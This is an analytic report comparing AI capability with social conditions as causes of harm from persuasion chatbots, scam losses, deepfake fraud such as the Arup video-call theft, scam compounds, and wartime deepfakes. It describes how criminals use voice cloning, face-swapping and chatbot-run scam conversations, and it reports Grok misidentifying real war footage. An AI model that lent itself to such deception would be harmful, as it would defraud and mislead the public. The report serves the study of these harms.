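*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, estimates that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching voters and draws on survey experiments with 10,417 people. The saving is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages, because a campaign still has to pay to get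 people's attention. The paper also finds that traditional methods are much easier to expand, since a campaign can pay to show a video to millions of people but cannot make them start a conversation with a chatbot.

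## Scam losses and where deepfake fraud is run from

Several governments can count the harm from scams year by year because stolen money, unlike a changed vote, usually leaves a record. Fraud should also be the strongest case for the view that model capability predicts harm better than social conditions do. A scam has to deceive only one person, and even Kapoor and Narayanan exempt scams from their argument that AI adds little.

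### Losses per person since 2021

In the United States, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) totals losses from complaints about internet crime, and the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) totals losses from consumers' fraud reports. The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI, so the two totals overlap. In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives the losses that banks and card companies confirm. In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) combines reports to five organizations and removes duplicates. In Singapore, the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* covers cases that victims reported.

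Each figure in the table is a total divided by the country's population that year, in local currency and not adjusted for inflation. British figures appear twice because most payment fraud there is card theft, in which the victim approves no payment. A deepfake could help with "authorized" fraud, in which criminals trick the account holder into sending the money.

| Year | US, FBI | US, FTC | Britain, all payment fraud | Britain, authorized only | Australia | Singapore |
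|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $21 | $18 | £20 | £8.70 | A$70 | S$116 |
| 2022 | $31 | $27 | £18 | £7.20 | A$119 | S$117 |
| 2023 | $37 | $30 | £17 | £6.70 | A$101 | S$110 |
| 2024 | $49 | $35 | £18 | £7.00 | A$75 | S$184 |
| 2025 | $61 | $46 | £18 | £8.30 | A$79 | S$149 |

As the tools improved, scam losses rose in some countries and fell in others. American losses nearly tripled by the FBI's count. British losses per person were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, although prices had risen by more than a fifth. Australian losses fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2024 and then rose a little. Singapore's were flat for three years, rose by two-thirds in 2024 and then fell by a fifth. In the first half of 2026, victims there lost S$410.6 million, 17.9 percent less than a year earlier, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

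English is a main language in all four countries, so the same chatbots and cloned voices worked in each. If better tools were the main cause of losses, the four trends should look more alike.

Levels of reported losses are harder to interpret than trends. At 2025 exchange rates, Singaporeans reported losing almost twice as much per person as Americans, although Singapore has some of the strongest police and banks in the world. Singaporeans are rich, and they may also be more willing to go to the police. In the United States, the FTC cites a study in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

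### What each government required of companies

Britain went furthest in making banks reimburse scam victims. Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of scams in which they authorized the payment themselves, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which enforces the rule, lets banks deduct the first £100 and caps each claim at £85,000. In the rule's first year, victims got back 88 percent of the losses it covered.

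Authorized losses then rose by 19 percent in 2025, the first full year under the rule. The rise may not mean the rule failed, because victims who expect a refund have a new reason to report. Some of the losses recorded in 2025 also came from scams that began before the reform, since UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and people can take years to realize that an investment or a romantic partner was fake.

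The increase came entirely from scams in which the victim pays the person they meant to pay, such as a fake investment broker or an online seller who never ships the goods. Losses from these scams rose by 35 percent to £437 million. Losses from scams in which a criminal poses as somebody the victim already means to pay or obey, such as a solicitor, a bank or a chief executive, fell from about £160 million to £139 million. Their share of authorized losses fell from over half in 2020 to under a quarter.

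Voice cloning should help impersonators most, so this decline is hard to explain if model capability predicts harm. British banks have also built defenses against impersonation. They check whether the name a customer types matches the account, and show a warning before the payment goes through. These checks don't help when the customer trusts a fake broker and types the real name on the broker's account.

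Australia first relied on telephone companies to stop scams. A code that took effect in 2020 requires them to trace and block scam calls, and the industry extended it to text messages in 2022. In 2025, telephone companies blocked more than 492 million calls and 153 million texts. Reports of scams that began with a phone call were 73.7 percent lower in 2025 than in 2021. The government also opened the National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to share information between agencies and companies. Scam losses fell by 29.7 percent between the 2022 peak and 2025, according to the centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*.

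A broader law, the Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025. It can impose duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, but the government had not yet named the sectors it covers when the 2025 figures came out in March 2026. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *Wrong direction* criticises the law for "gathering dust" as losses rose again. Australia's big decline came before this law, so blocking, bank checks and publicity are likelier causes. The consumer group Choice's *Scams getting worse where new protections won’t apply* warns that criminals are moving to online channels that the framework does not reach.

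In June 2024, Singapore issued codes of practice requiring Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the marketplace Carousell to detect and disrupt scams. From December 2024, banks and telephone companies that had neglected their duties had to compensate victims of some phishing scams. Since July 2025, police have been able to restrict the bank account of a victim who still believes the scammer. In October 2025, the authorities began to limit banking and phone services for people who lend their accounts to criminals, and courts have been able to order caning since December 30, 2025. New codes followed in August 2026.

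The codes allow a comparison between platforms within one country and one year. In 2025, scam cases that began on Facebook fell by 39.6 percent, on Instagram by 44.9 percent and on Telegram by 44.7 percent. Cases that began on TikTok, which the 2024 codes did not cover, rose by 37.8 percent. Scammers on all four platforms could use the same AI tools. Some may have moved to TikTok, but cases there rose by only about 750, while cases on Facebook fell by roughly 3,500. The decline did not last on Carousell, where cases rose by 17 percent in the first half of 2026.

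The United States has no general rule that makes a bank repay customers who were tricked into authorizing a transfer. The FTC instead sues American companies that help foreign scammers. In June 2025, the payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million over its work for alleged tech-support scammers. Of the countries compared, the United States had the weakest duties on companies and the fastest growth in losses, as the conditions view predicts, but its agencies also count different things and its victims pay in different ways.

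### Revisions, large cases and cryptocurrency

Official figures change after publication, sometimes by more than the trend they describe. Singapore's police first put losses for the first half of 2024 at S$385.6 million, then raised the figure to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). The figure for the first half of 2025 has since risen from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million. If the police revise the figure for the first half of 2026 upward by the same proportion, the fall of 17.9 percent will shrink to about 10 percent.

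British data have the same problem. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported that cases of authorized fraud fell by 20 percent in 2024, a drop UK Finance credited to better detection and public awareness. In UK Finance's 2026 report, however, the number of cases in 2024 is almost the same as in 2023.

A few victims can also shift a small country's total losses. Four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of Singapore's losses in 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Excluding those cases from the 2024 total, losses rose slightly in 2025 instead of falling. A few large losses have less effect on the number of cases, which fell by 27.6 percent in 2025.

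Banks cannot claw back money that scammers receive in cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency accounted for 54 percent of the losses that the FBI recorded in 2025. In Singapore, its share of losses rose from 6.8 percent in 2023 to almost 25 percent in 2024 (Chua, 2025, *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*). Growth in cryptocurrency losses made up about half of the total increase in 2024. The share had dropped to 16 percent by the first half of 2026.

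Britons lost about $4 per person to investment scams in 2025 on UK Finance's figures, compared with $25 for Americans and about $20 for Australians. Bank data may miss losses when a customer moves money to their own account at an exchange and then sends cryptocurrency to a criminal, and Britain's reimbursement rule does not cover the second transfer. Some of the difference between Britain and the United States therefore reflects what each country counts, which makes Britain look safer than it is.

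### What share of losses involves AI

The British, Australian and Singaporean totals do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not. The FBI did so for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, 2.2 percent of all complaints, and these involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3 percent of all losses.

Even at face value, that amount is too small to explain the American trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose by $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. AI would account for only about a fifth of that increase even if nobody had lost money to AI scams in 2024 and none of the 2025 victims of AI scams would have lost money without AI.

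The true share could be much higher. Victims can report AI only if they noticed it, and people seldom notice that a chatbot wrote or translated the messages. The FBI concludes that many victims of investment scams do not realize AI may have been involved. The reported share could also be too high, because a complaint with "AI-related information" may describe a fake trading program that claimed to use AI, and a victim may mistake an actor's video for a deepfake. The FBI's tables also give two different counts of complaints that involved both AI and cryptocurrency, 7,623 and 8,712.

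Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that AI-enabled fraud caused $6.3 billion in losses, including losses victims never reported. That is about seven times the FBI's figure. The group also multiplied total losses by about seven, so AI-enabled fraud remains roughly 4 percent of the total. The calculation does not adjust for victims who reported a scam without recognizing that it used AI.

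Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. Most of that gap arises because investment scams, which cause large losses whatever the method, make up a larger share of the AI complaints. The gap is different within each type of crime.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Share of losses tied to AI | Average loss, AI complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
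|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Tech or customer support | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Business email compromise means posing as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payment. The average loss in AI cases of this kind comes from only 135 complaints, so one large theft could have doubled it. In romance and tech-support scams, victims who mentioned AI lost less than others. One possible reason is that the clumsiest AI fakes are the easiest to recognize and may also bring in the least money.

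### Whether AI makes a scam more profitable

The most quoted estimate comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments for police forces and exchanges. In January 2026 it reported that scam operations whose wallets had paid sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million each on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 for operations with no such payments. These figures are revenue rather than profit, because Chainalysis could not see wages or other costs. Large operations can also afford more tools, and a scam may buy AI because it is already doing well. Following the same operations before and after their first AI purchase would help show whether AI raises revenue or successful scams are more likely to buy it. Chainalysis also sells more tracing software when its customers worry about fraud.

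Deloitte, which advises banks on fraud, forecast in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded that year for internet crime of every kind, though journalists often present both of Deloitte's sums as losses to AI. The FBI did not yet count AI-related crime separately.

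In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, claim that AI raises criminals' success rate. BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions show scam attempts up by 62 percent in 2025, while the banks' confirmed cases of authorized fraud rose by only 7 percent. The two counts use different definitions, but they provide no evidence that a larger share of attempts succeeded.

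Academic experiments have less commercial interest behind them. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Messages researched and written by AI got 54 percent of recipients to click on a link, the same as messages by human experts, while ordinary spam got 12 percent. The AI's advantage over the experts was its lower cost. The researchers estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable against large groups, because criminals would no longer pay for research on each target. However, a click is only the first step towards a loss.

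Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) studied the long conversations that romance and investment scams depend on. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and concluded that 87 percent of the labor was structured conversation that software could take over. In a small blinded trial, 46 percent of participants complied with a request from an AI agent after days of chatting, compared with 18 percent for human operators. The request was harmless, and volunteers have less reason to be careful than people with savings at stake. Still, the study is the clearest evidence that a better model could increase what a scam earns from each target as well as reduce its costs.

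### The Arup fraud

The victim in the Hong Kong case that Ferrara recounts was Arup, a British engineering firm. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but was reassured by a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues, all of them fabricated. The employee then made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

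The fake video mattered here in a way that the election fakes did not, because it gave a suspicious person the kind of proof that would normally settle the question. This is a clear example of Ferrara's argument about old checks, and it happened in a city with capable police, working courts and well-regulated banks.

But those institutions had no part in the decision to pay. Arup's procedures allowed an employee to send a large sum based on a video call that the criminals had arranged. Calling the officer back on a known number would probably have stopped the fraud, however good the video was. The criminals also needed local accounts to receive the money, and Singapore's restrictions on people who lend out their accounts target that step.

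It is also unclear how much difference the deepfake made. Criminals took $3 billion from American businesses through email compromise in 2025, and victims linked only 1 percent of that to AI. A gang that cannot fake a meeting can still send an ordinary forged invoice to a different company.

Police in Singapore have since described similar schemes. A supposed executive announces a secret merger, a fake lawyer joins in, and the victim signs a nondisclosure agreement meant to stop them from consulting colleagues. Only some cases include a manipulated Zoom call. Losses to business email compromise in Singapore fell from S$88.5 million in 2024 to S$35.3 million in 2025, then rose to S$57.3 million in the first six months of 2026, almost three times the figure for the same period a year earlier. The rise in 2026 is consistent with the view that harm follows model capability, but the fall in 2025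 is not, and a few large thefts could account for either change.

### Scam compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos

Investment scams, the costliest kind in all four countries, depend more on months of friendly messages than on a single convincing fake. The FBI reports that criminal organizations in Southeast Asia, using trafficked people as forced labor, run most of the cryptocurrency investment scams that cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. These groups operate where institutions are weak or corrupt, but their victims live mainly in countries with strong institutions.

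Many of the compounds began as casinos. Chinese investors had built gambling resorts in Cambodia, particularly in the coastal city of Sihanoukville, but the government banned online gambling in 2019, and the pandemic then kept customers away. Owners turned hotels and casinos into guarded offices for online fraud. Recruiters advertised well-paid jobs in technology or customer service, and guards took recruits' passports when they arrived. Workers who missed their targets or tried to leave faced beatings, and their families often had to pay a ransom.

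In Myanmar, civil war after the 2021 coup left border areas under the control of militias, which rent land to developers and protect them. KK Park, one of the largest compounds, is across a river from Thailand in territory controlled by a militia allied with the army. In Laos, the compounds cluster in the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, whose operator, Zhao Wei, has been under US sanctions since 2018 for alleged drug trafficking, money laundering and other crimes.

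Corruption also protects scam operations in countries at peace. The US Treasury sanctioned a Cambodian senator, Ly Yong Phat, in September 2024 over the abuse of trafficked workers at a resort he owned. In August 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia were being forced to carry out online scams.

The compounds were already operating on this scale when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so generative AI cannot have created them. Land beyond the reach of the police, officials willing to ignore the crimes, and captive workers made them possible.

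The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) argues that AI has since made them more dangerous. In October 2024 it reported that mentions of deepfake products for criminals had risen by more than 600 percent on the Telegram channels and underground markets it monitored, and it identified more than ten sellers of deepfake software that catered to fraud groups in the region. UNODC also describes scammers using chatbots to write and translate messages, and using face-swapping software on video calls to look like the person in a dating profile's stolen photographs.

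These findings are about the supply of the software. The 600 percent rise in advertisements started from a low base and does not show how many compounds bought the software or what they earned with it. UNODC's estimate of the industry's profits, just under $40 billion a year, covers all the compounds' work, with or without AI.

Compounds were still imprisoning people to type messages when these reports were written, which suggests that AI had not replaced these workers. Forced labor is cheap, which weakens the incentive to automate. But if Gressel's team is right about how much of the work software can do, this could change, and a gang might run the same scam from an apartment in any country. Weak states would then matter less to fraud than they do now. This is plausible, but a small gang would still need a way to launder the money, which is a large part of what the compounds' partners provide.

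### Crackdowns and displacement

Governments and armed groups have repeatedly acted against the compounds. In October 2023, armed groups in northern Myanmar began an offensive against the army and promised to wipe out scam centers. Authorities there handed more than 40,000 suspects to China that year. Thailand cut electricity to Myanmar border towns in February 2025, and militias then released about 7,000 people. The US Justice Department charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, in October 2025 and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin.

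UNODC found in April 2025 that operators had responded by spreading into more remote parts of the region and into Africa, South America and the Pacific. Losses in the victims' countries give little evidence that the scams were interrupted for long. American losses rose by 26 percent in 2025, although many of those scams may have begun before the raids.

Crackdowns may also have changed whom the compounds target. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in 2025 that Beijing had encouraged operators to pursue Americans by acting mainly against groups that robbed Chinese citizens. If it is right, China's crackdown caused some of the increase in American losses. AI translation would have made it easier to switch targets, so the policing and the tools would each have had less effect alone.

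In 2025 Australia's reported losses to investment scams fell by 11.4 percent, while American losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 25 percent. A shift towards English-speaking victims should have hurt Australians too, because the scam compounds could reach both countries with the same workers and software.

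## Wars in Ukraine, Sudan, South Asia and the Middle East

Fakes ought to be most dangerous in a war, because reporters often cannot reach the fighting, governments hide their losses, and people under fire have to use news they cannot check to decide whether to flee. If social conditions predict harm better than model capability does, fakes should do more damage in wars than in peaceful elections. If the effects of capability and conditions multiply each other, that damage should also have grown quickly since 2022, as AI video went from clumsy to realistic.

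As with elections, it is easier to count the fakes than to trace a consequence to one of them. In a war, the consequence could be that a unit surrenders, a family leaves home or a mob attacks someone.

### The Zelensky surrender video

On March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was about a minute long and also circulated on social media, Michigan Public (2022) reported. Within a day, people had debunked it and taken it down.

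The deepfake of Zelensky ordering surrender appeared while Russian troops were trying to take Kyiv, and its message was about as harmful as any a deepfake could carry in a war. It failed partly because it was crude. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC journalist who specializes in fakes, ranked it among the worst deepfakes he had seen. Ukraine was also prepared, because the government's Center for Strategic Communication had warned on March 2 that the enemy might be preparing exactly this video, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky could reply fast.

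One event cannot show which of these reasons mattered more. The warning and the reply would probably have worked against a flawless video too, because a soldier who has heard the president deny an order does not need to spot bad lip movements. But they depended on Zelensky being free and able to broadcast. A realistic fake released while his communications were down would have been much harder to counter.

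No soldier is known to have surrendered because of the video.

### Fake Ukrainian soldiers since 2025

By late 2025, anybody could make lifelike clips with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. As Russian troops closed in on Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in eastern Ukraine, pro-Russian accounts spread dozens of AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or giving up their weapons, according to AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) examined one clip for Euronews in which a young man says in Ukrainian that he is only 23 and does not want to die. People shared it with Hungarian, German and English subtitles, and one Hungarian version had 1.8 million views.

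Most such clips got little attention. The German broadcaster DW looked at a TikTok account that had posted dozens of them. Most had a few thousand views, but four had more than 800,000 each, and the most popular had over 2.1 million.

The evidence that people believed these videos is stronger than the evidence for the Zelensky fake. Aleksei Gubanov, a streamer who fled Russia because he had criticized Vladimir Putin, discovered that somebody had used his face for a soldier who begs not to be sent to Pokrovsk. He told NBC News, in *ultrarealistic AI videos attempt to portray Ukrainian soldiers in peril*, that tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands, had left comments consoling the soldiers or blaming Ukraine's leaders. These numbers are his impression, and some of the comments may have come from the accounts spreading the videos.

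Better quality therefore seems to have led more people to believe the videos, but nobody has documented a consequence. The 2022 video addressed Ukrainian soldiers, who could have obeyed it immediately, while the subtitled clips addressed people in countries whose governments decide whether to help Ukraine. The harm from the clips would be a gradual loss of support for that help. To detect it, pollsters would have to separate the effect of the clips from that of everything else Hungarians and Germans hear about the war, including pro-Kremlin messages from Hungary's then-governing party.

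Such videos have continued to appear. In July 2026, AI-generated videos on social media showed Polish soldiers criticizing Ukraine, the EU and the Polish government. Experts in Poland and Ukraine linked them to a Russian campaign, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign* (2026). Their continued use shows only that they are cheap to make.

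### Cloned voices in Sudan

Sudan had much weaker defenses against fakes. A civil war between the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, began there in April 2023. That August, a TikTok channel called The Voice of Sudan started posting what it said were leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the dictator the army had overthrown in 2019. The recordings received hundreds of thousands of views, according to BBC's *AI* (2023). AI Incident Database's *Omar al-Bashir* reports that experts found several of them were a political commentator's broadcasts converted into Bashir's voice. Bashir had been in detention since his overthrow, so he could not answer a fake on camera as Zelensky had.

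Other Sudanese fakes were more inflammatory. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* describes a video in which the American ambassador appears to say that the United States plans to reduce the influence of Islam in the country. In March 2024, the X account of a TV and radio presenter shared a recording in which the head of the army seems to order the killing of civilians and the use of snipers.

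The BBC and the Daily Mail, both British, exposed the Bashir recordings and the ambassador video. A correction published abroad may reach few of the people who heard the original, and the fighting left few Sudanese newsrooms able to check anything. If social conditions predict harm better than model capability does, fakes should have done the most damage in Sudan.

Nobody has traced a killing, a military order or a family's flight to any of these recordings. The war has driven millions of Sudanese from their homes, but attacks on their towns are enough to explain that. The lack of evidence is a weaker sign of no harm in Sudan than in Ukraine, because so few people in Sudan could collect it.

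Both sides have killed civilians, so people who hear the faked recording of the army chief have good reason to think he could give such an order, and those who believe it may take revenge. Once people know that someone has faked an order, a commander who really gives one can also claim that a recording of it is AI-generated.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India launched missile strikes on Pakistani territory. Pakistan retaliated, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on May 10.

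Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts about the fighting between India and Pakistan for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. They found that old or unrelated footage was the most common form of false content from both countries. People passed off footage of bombing in Gaza as Indian strikes on Karachi, and footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia as an attack by an Indian aircraft carrier. Of 437 posts they examined, only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction written by X users that appears only if contributors with differing views rate it helpful.

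There were fewer AI fakes, but one of them, an image of a cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins, had the largest audience, with 9.6 million views. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group, judged the most consequential AI video to be one made by altering footage from 2024, in which the Pakistani army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. According to ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), the most popular copy had 824,800 views, and neither of the two leading copies received a Community Note, while an AI video in which Donald Trump threatened to "erase Pakistan" received one within a day. ISD suggests that the Chaudhry video was harder for X's users and detection tools to check because he is less famous.

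The false story that spread furthest into the news needed no AI. On May 8 a Hindu nationalist account wrote that the port of Karachi was in ashes, and the post got two million views. At least ten Indian news channels then claimed that India had attacked the port. ABP News, Zee News and others also reported that Indian forces had killed a terrorist named Qari Mohammad Iqbal. He was a local teacher killed by Pakistani shelling, and the police in his district called the reports baseless. Both cases were newsroom failures, and a better video generator would have made little difference.

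Sharing a claim was poor evidence of believing it here, because one influential Indian account told its followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". Some of the AI content also did harm whether or not anybody believed it. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Pakistani group Digital Rights Foundation, documents AI videos that sexualized Indian women, including a real air force pilot, Shivangi Singh. Others built on a false rumor that Pakistan had captured a female pilot.

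Khan and colleagues cite an analysis by Indian journalists concluding that people timed false stories to push both governments into more aggressive positions. The analysis is evidence of those people's aims, but it doesn't show that the stories affected government decisions. India's first strikes came before the many false claims of victory, and the two sides stopped fighting while those claims were still spreading. False claims may have made the days in between more dangerous, but nobody has identified a military decision that depended on one.

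Hate speech also rose before the missile strikes. From the day of the Pahalgam attack to May 2, the research group India Hate Lab recorded 64 gatherings in India where people made hate speeches, according to New India Abroad. The speakers were reacting to real killings. Videos of most of the events appeared on social media and may have spread the anger further.

### Israel and Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the two countries exchanged strikes for twelve days. The BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reports that the three most-viewed fake videos its verification team found had over 100 million views in total. Emmanuelle Saliba, of the analyst group Get Real, told the team that this was the first conflict in which people had used generative AI at scale.

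Older methods still did very well, as the most-viewed examples from the two wars of 2025 show.

| Method | India and Pakistan, May | Israel and Iran, June |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | Ruined stadium in Rawalpindi, 9.6 million views | Missiles falling on Tel Aviv, 27 million |
| Video game | Combat clip posted by Pakistan's government, 2.4 million | Israeli jet shot down, 21.1 million |
| Recycled footage | Philadelphia plane crash, 2.9 million | Earlier missile strikes, over 20 million |

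The table compares individual popular posts, not the total audience for each method, and the figures come from different platforms. In June the gap in audience between the most popular AI image and the most popular game clip was small. People could already get a picture of a burning jet from a flight simulator.

Fakes also appeared mainly where people lacked real pictures. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, reports in *The First AI War* that its staff expected the usual old images when explosions hit Tehran on June 13 but found none, because residents were posting so much genuine footage. AI videos of a ruined Tel Aviv appeared within a day of Iran striking back. Similarly, Jency Jacob, who runs the Indian fact-checking website BOOM, said in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that Indian audiences felt less need for invented images after officials showed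 pictures of what the strikes had hit. Both observations fit Simon and Altay's argument that demand limits the effect of fakes, but they come from a few fact-checkers rather than a count.

Some of the demand for fakes came from governments. Iranian state media published an AI-generated image of an Israeli F-35 that Iran had supposedly shot down, and officials repeated the claim for weeks. On July 10, state television withdrew the claim and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". Lisa Kaplan, of the analyst group Alethea, told the BBC that if all the clips of downed jets had been real, Iran would have destroyed 15 percent of Israel's F-35s.

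There is no measure of how many Iranians believed the claim, and no evidence that it affected the fighting, since both air forces knew how many jets they had. Some of the people who spread it did make money from it. Daily Iran Military, a pro-Iranian account on X, doubled its following to 1.4 million in six days, and some platforms pay accounts for views.

### The war on Iran in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because Israel and Iran had fought eight months earlier and AI video had improved since. Dale recalls in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* that most fake images of the war in Ukraine in 2022 were mislabelled clips or crude Photoshop work. By 2026, people could use AI to depict a realistic explosion in a city of their choice.

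The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Copeland, of the BBC's verification team, reported that AI-made videos and satellite images had drawn hundreds of millions of views in total. That suggests growth since June 2025, but the BBC did not publish the same measure for both wars.

EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) summarizes 1,690 articles that 34 European fact-checking organizations published in March. Of these, 665 concerned the war, and 338 (20 percent of the total) dealt with AI-made content on any topic. The AI share was three percentage points higher than in February but the same as in January, before the war began.

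Brookings, an American think tank, searched X's Community Notes for words related to AI and found over 5,000 notes containing them since the start of the war. These made up 7 to 8 percent of all notes, compared with 1.5 percent around the 2024 American election. The increase began before the war, with surges after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

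It appears that the war gave people a subject for their fakes, while better and cheaper tools raised the proportion made with AI. As in Bangladesh, the capability view fits the number of fakes well. The American figures are rough, though. The search terms included "bots" and "palm" (the name of an old Google model), so a note about automated accounts or a palm tree might count. A note also records only what its writer suspected. But the search used the same terms throughout, so these errors are unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

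Brookings argues that AI was especially useful to Iran, which was militarily weaker and needed American voters to tire of the war. This plausibly explains Iran's motive. Brookings saw early signs that Trump's supporters were dividing over the war, but his promise to end "forever wars" meant it would divide them even without fakes. There is no published evidence that fake videos changed American opinion or any military decision.

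### Asking Grok whether a video is real

During these wars, many people on X checked images by asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the platform. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 of Grok's posts from June 2025. About a third of them, more than 40,000, answered requests to verify something (Euronews, 2025). The study found these replies inaccurate and inconsistent.

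| Date | What the footage was | What Grok told users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI-altered video of Pakistan's army spokesman | No evidence of AI |
| May 2025 | Old video of Khartoum airport | Missile strike on a Pakistani air base |
| May 2025 | Wildfires in Chile | Indian attack on the city of Sialkot |
| June 2025 | AI video of trucks carrying missiles | Real, with Newsweek and Reuters as support |
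| March 2026 | Real ruins of a school in Minab, Iran | An earlier attack in another country |
| March 2026 | Israeli strike in Gaza | Recent footage of Tehran |

BOOM documented the errors about the spokesman and the wildfires. Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* describes the one about the airport, and the BBC reported the one about the missile trucks. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* describes the confusion of Gaza with Tehran. Fact-checkers collected these cases because the answers were wrong, so the cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

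These mistakes don't fit the capability view well, because they happened when AI systems were too weak rather than too capable. A chatbot that verified images reliably would reduce harm. But improvements since May 2025 did not prevent the errors of March 2026, and in some cases no model could have known the answer. India, for example, did not admit until June 2025 that it had lost fighter jets in May. In the first hours of an attack, a chatbot has little to search except the same disputed posts its users are asking about.

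People also had fewer alternatives. X relies on volunteers to write corrections, and Meta began moving toward the same approach in January 2025. Brookings points out that a company can assign more staff to a crisis but cannot require volunteers to help.

### Real images dismissed as AI

Better fakes also make it easier to deny real events. During the June 2025 war, a genuine video showed a missile hitting a busy Tehran street and throwing cars into the air. Many people online dismissed it as AI-made regime propaganda, according to Factnameh. In March 2026, accounts presented real footage of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI-generated to support a rumor that he was dead. EDMO lists this among the four false stories that circulated most widely in the EU that month. Grok also told users that real Netanyahu videos were deepfakes.

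The doubts had some basis. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that early in the war Netanyahu's official account had posted a video in which he appeared to speak Farsi, and that Spanish fact-checkers found the audio to be AI-generated. Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher who studies Iran's online propaganda, told PolitiFact that Iran's government had illustrated real deaths with fabricated images, which gave "ammunition" to people who denied that the bombing had happened.

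The Minab school is the most troubling case. When people shared real footage of the destruction, Grok told some of them that it showed a 2021 attack on a girls' school in Kabul and called it an "old hoax". According to another BOOM article, Grok had placed the same video in two countries within 24 hours. Anyone who wanted to deny the deaths could quote Grok's answers.

People can deny real events without the help of AI. AI content made up only a small part of the false and misleading material in the early days of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, according to Brookings. Real footage from Gaza later circulated with false claims that it showed Karachi, Sialkot, Tehran or Israel. Viewers who learn that footage of a bombed street does not show Pakistan may then doubt the same footage when they see it as evidence from Gaza.

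The Tehran video gives the capability view its best wartime support, since nobody in 2022 could have plausibly claimed that a detailed street scene was AI-generated. But social conditions also played a part, because people dismissed the video partly out of distrust for a government that had lied to them. Iran's use of AI fakes gave them another reason to dismiss it, so AI tools and distrust seem to reinforce each other.

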